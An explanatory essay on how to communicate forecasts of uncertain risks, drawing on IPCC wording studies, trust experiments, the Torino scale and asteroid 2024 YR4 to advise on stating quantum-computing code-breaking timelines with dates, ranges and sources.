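It is reasonable to assume that the risk of a flood is the same every year, but this is rarely true of a new technology, which may be impossible for years and then become likely. Two forecasters can therefore give the same probability for the next 30 years but disagree about how the risk changes during that time, which planners need to know.

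| Forecaster's belief | Risk by year 10 | Risk by year 20 | Risk by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year throughout | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| No risk for 20 years, then 3% a year | 0% | 0% | 26% |

A useful forecast gives the probability by each of several dates, including the earliest date by which preparation could be finished. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of an event at 26% within 30 years, but the first thinks the risk is 1% every year and the second thinks there is no risk for the first 20 years. If preparation takes ten years, waiting ten years to start raises the chance that the event comes before preparation is finished by about nine percentage points under the first forecast, and not at all under the second. Someone who heard only "26% within 30 years" could not tell the two forecasts apart.

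The forecast also has to define the event. "Quantum computers will break encryption" could mean that a laboratory breaks one key in ten days, or that criminals can break any key in minutes. The second could come years after the first. Some of the confusion over the forecasts that followed *AI 2027* arose because people compared dates for different events.

Finally, writers should say who made the forecast. "Experts believe" could refer to one engineer at a company that builds quantum computers or to a survey of hundreds of academics. Readers who know the source can allow for the forecasters' interests and look up their earlier predictions.

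### How people read "unlikely"

Many organisations avoid numbers altogether. According to *Verbal probabilities*, professionals from intelligence analysts to doctors prefer to give forecasts in words, partly because a number can seem more precise than the evidence allows. But people disagree about what the words mean.

In IPCC reports, "very likely" officially means a probability above 90%, "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the terms, some could also look up the official meanings, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each term.

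A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those whose sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Part of this confusion may come from the sentences, since three of the six that used these two terms contained a double negative, such as "unlikely that" something "will not" happen. But people in 24 countries have since made the same kind of mistake, reading the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

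Letting readers look up the official meanings of terms like "likely" helped only a little. Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. That is still a lot of misreading, but Budescu and colleagues reasonably recommend using both the word and the numbers, as in "likely (80–90%)".

Specialists do not agree on the words either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought it could describe an avalanche on only eight slopes in 100. Perhaps an 8% chance seems high to a forecaster compared with the usual risk. A security engineer who calls an attack "likely" may be making a similar comparison, and an outsider would have no way of knowing.

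### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether this fear is justified. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. One group saw only the figure. A second also saw a range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

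| What people saw | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal caution | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in its source, while the verbal caution reduced both. In the combined data from the first four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on trust in the source. The verbal caution lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations.

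In the fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as participants who saw no range.

These results are encouraging for anyone who has to give an uncertain date, but they concern facts about the present, and the ranges were narrower than those in most forecasts of new technology. A reader may accept that unemployment is between 3.7% and 4.1% and still think that an expert who puts a risk between 10% and 50% knows nothing. In one experiment, doubling the stated uncertainty made no significant difference to trust. This suggests that a wide range may not be much worse than a narrow one, but someone would have to test this with real forecasts.

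### How astronomers warn about asteroids

Astronomers have more practice than most scientists at announcing that a disaster has a small chance of happening on a particular day. They use the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. It combines the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth with the damage it would do. The table summarises some of the levels NASA lists.

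| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much harm |
| 1 | a routine discovery that gives the public no reason for concern |
| 3 | at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area; officials and the public should pay attention if it is less than ten years away |
| 6 | a serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe; governments may need to plan if it is less than 30 years away |
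| 8–10 | a certain collision, with damage ranging from local destruction to a threat to civilisation |

The first version of the Torino scale frightened people. *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) reports that level 1 originally covered "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers understood this to mean that someone should keep tracking the object, but Richard Binzel, the planetary scientist who created the scale, found that the public thought scientists were checking "if we're going to die". The astronomers kept the calculations and changed the wording of each level to make clearer who should pay attention. They also added that further observations would most likely bring objects at the lower levels down to zero.

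Astronomers debated whether to keep early results to themselves. In 2002 a journalist spotted a possible collision on a NASA web page and spread the story, and new observations ruled it out within days. An International Astronomical Union working group still decided that astronomers should publish what they know after a few days of checking, because the public pays for their work.

### Why the risk from 2024 YR4 rose before it fell

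The scale had its most public test in early 2025. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, now called 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. A month later the chance passed 1% and the asteroid reached level 3. Before then, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), only two asteroids had been rated above level 1.

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimated chance of impact then climbed to 2.3% and, on 18 February, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% by the end of the month.

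The estimated chance of a collision changed because new observations narrowed down the asteroid's position, while its course stayed the same. Early observations could only place it, in December 2032, somewhere along a long strip of space that included the Earth. Suppose the strip was 1.3 million kilometres long and the asteroid was equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it would fill 1% of the strip, and the chance of a collision would be 1%. If new observations cut the strip to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth was still inside, the chance would rise to 3%. If later observations left a shorter strip that missed the Earth, the chance would fall to zero.

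ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. When the chance in the example was 1%, there was about a one in three chance that new observations would leave the Earth inside the strip and raise the estimate to 3%, and a two in three chance that they would reduce it to zero. These outcomes average to the original 1%, so a rise to 3% did not mean that the danger would keep growing, and the asteroid would still miss 97 times out of 100.

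### Why technologies have no Torino scale

A similar scale for dangerous technologies would be useful, but astronomers have several advantages. One is that they can measure an orbit, and each good observation makes it more certain. NASA and ESA used much the same observations, and their estimates peaked at similar values, 3.1% and 2.8%. By contrast, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk still disagreed widely after weeks of argument.

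Astronomers can also compare a new asteroid with many earlier ones that turned out to be harmless. There is no similar record for AI takeovers, so nobody can work out how often a 10% warning comes true.

Unlike asteroids, people respond to forecasts, so a forecast about a technology can change when it arrives and how much harm it does. A government that hears that a code-breaking quantum computer is possible by 2030 may spend more on building one, which brings the danger closer, or may hurry to replace its encryption, which makes the danger less harmful. Defra Science Advisory Council's *Communicating Risk* (2017), written for the British environment department, uses "indeterminacy" for outcomes that are unpredictable because people, technology and the environment change together.

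One remedy is to publish two estimates. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of serious damage by 2035 if organisations carry on as they are, and a 1% chance if they finish replacing their encryption by 2032. If they finish on time and no serious damage occurs by 2035, people can see that she expected this and had not predicted a disaster. The preparedness paradox would still make it hard to prove that the 10% estimate was right.

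Another problem with copying the Torino scale is that its levels don't depend on when the collision would happen. A 2% chance of the same collision gets the same level whether the date is 2032 or 2090. Astronomers can add the decade in a note, and they also have the more technical Palermo scale, which accounts for time. But for a technology that takes ten years to prepare for, the time left is too important to put in a note.

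### How to change a date in public

Forecasters who follow the evidence have to change their estimates, and each change can look like an admission of failure. Binzel complained to Rayl that when astronomers announce a one in 50 chance of a collision and later rule it out, many reporters write that the astronomers made a mistake.

NASA (2026) showed how to avoid some of this when it revised another estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4. After the danger to the Earth had passed, there was still a chance that it would hit the Moon. In March 2026 NASA announced that the asteroid would miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. The announcement included the old estimate of 4.3% and the new observations from the James Webb Space Telescope, and explained that NASA's knowledge of the orbit had improved but the orbit itself had not shifted. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth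 object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the same observations rule out any collision with the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

A technology forecaster can seldom rule anything out, so she should also explain what would change her mind again. An imaginary notice about quantum computers might read:

> In January we estimated a 20% chance that, by the end of 2035, a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. We now estimate 30%, because new designs need far fewer qubits. We would raise the estimate again if someone ran a long calculation on 100 error-corrected qubits, and lower it if error rates stopped improving for two years.

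The notice uses a fixed date because "within ten years" refers to a later year every time someone repeats it. In Mosca and Piani's survey of quantum experts, the high average for the next ten years rose by 15 points between 2024 and 2025, but the ten-year period also ended a year later. The 2025 answers imply that each year just after the tenth adds about four points, so about four of the 15 points could have come from the later end date rather than from experts becoming more worried.

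Estimates for a fixed date also change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a machine will be built by 2030 and a 40% chance that it will be built by 2035. If 2030 ends without the machine and she has learned nothing else, her estimate for 2035 should fall to 33%, because she had given a 30% chance to the next five years and a 90% chance to the machine not being built by 2030, and 30 is a third of 90. She should explain that her estimate fell because time passed, not because she changed her mind.

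### The date of harm and the date to start

The public usually hears when a danger might arrive, but the people who have to prepare for it need to know when to start. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer will exist at 10% by 2033, 30% by 2038 and 50% by 2045. A water company needs five years to replace the digital signatures that protect its pumps, and it will accept no more than a 10% risk of finishing too late. It therefore has to finish by 2033 and start by 2028.

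A manager who heard only the median, 2045, might plan to start in 2040. If the forecaster later moved the median to 2050 and left the 10% date at 2033, newspapers could report a five-year delay, but the company would still have to start by 2028.

Under Mosca's inequality, a company needs to start replacing its encryption years before a quantum computer can break it. If that could happen in 2033, customer records have to stay secret for five years, and the replacement takes another five, the company should have started in 2023. A warning that gives only the 2033 date would leave managers thinking they had seven years to spare.

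### Two bad sentences and a better one

Here is an alarming sentence of a kind that was common in 2026:

> Quantum computers are about to destroy the internet's encryption, and it may already be too late.

And here is a dismissive one:

> Quantum computers can barely factor 21, so nobody needs to worry about this for decades.

Each contains something true. Spies may already have copied messages that they can read later, and today's machines are far too small to break encryption. But the first sentence gives readers no odds and nothing to do, while the second treats the weakness of today's machines as a forecast for the next few decades. A better statement could use the figures from the 2025 survey:

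> No publicly known quantum computer can break the encryption in common use. Experts were asked in 2025 how likely it is that one will be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. The 26 experts' answers averaged 28–49% by about 2035 and 51–70% by about 2040. Replacing encryption can take many years, so banks, hospitals and governments should start now, beginning with the data that must stay secret longest. Most people only need to keep their devices up to date.

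The statement directs the urgency of the first sentence at the organisations that can act on it and the reassurance of the second at everyone else. A longer version should mention that the survey's organisers sell protection against quantum computers. From December 2026 onwards, it should also mention the weaknesses AI companies have found in existing encryption, which are a separate reason to hurry.

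### Can careful wording compete?

One objection is that hardly anyone will share a paragraph like that. In December 2026, a few dramatic posts on X shaped the discussion before NIST had published anything. If careful speakers hold back, the public will hear only the dramatic claims.

An accurate number can attract plenty of attention. NASA did not need to exaggerate the asteroid's 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, and NBC New York reported that the coverage had made the Torino scale better known than ever. The fear-appeal experiments also found that very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, so making a message more frightening may help less than it seems to. A post without a date is also of little use to a computer manager who has to plan a replacement.

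Astronomers had an easier job explaining asteroid risk because everyone can picture an asteroid, no company stood to lose money if people believed the estimate, and the public did not have to do anything. In a dispute over AI or Bitcoin, opponents will quote whichever half of a careful statement suits them. The best defence is to publish early and to write a short version that is still accurate when someone quotes it alone, such as "Code-breaking quantum computer more likely than not by about 2040, surveyed experts say; banks should start switching now."
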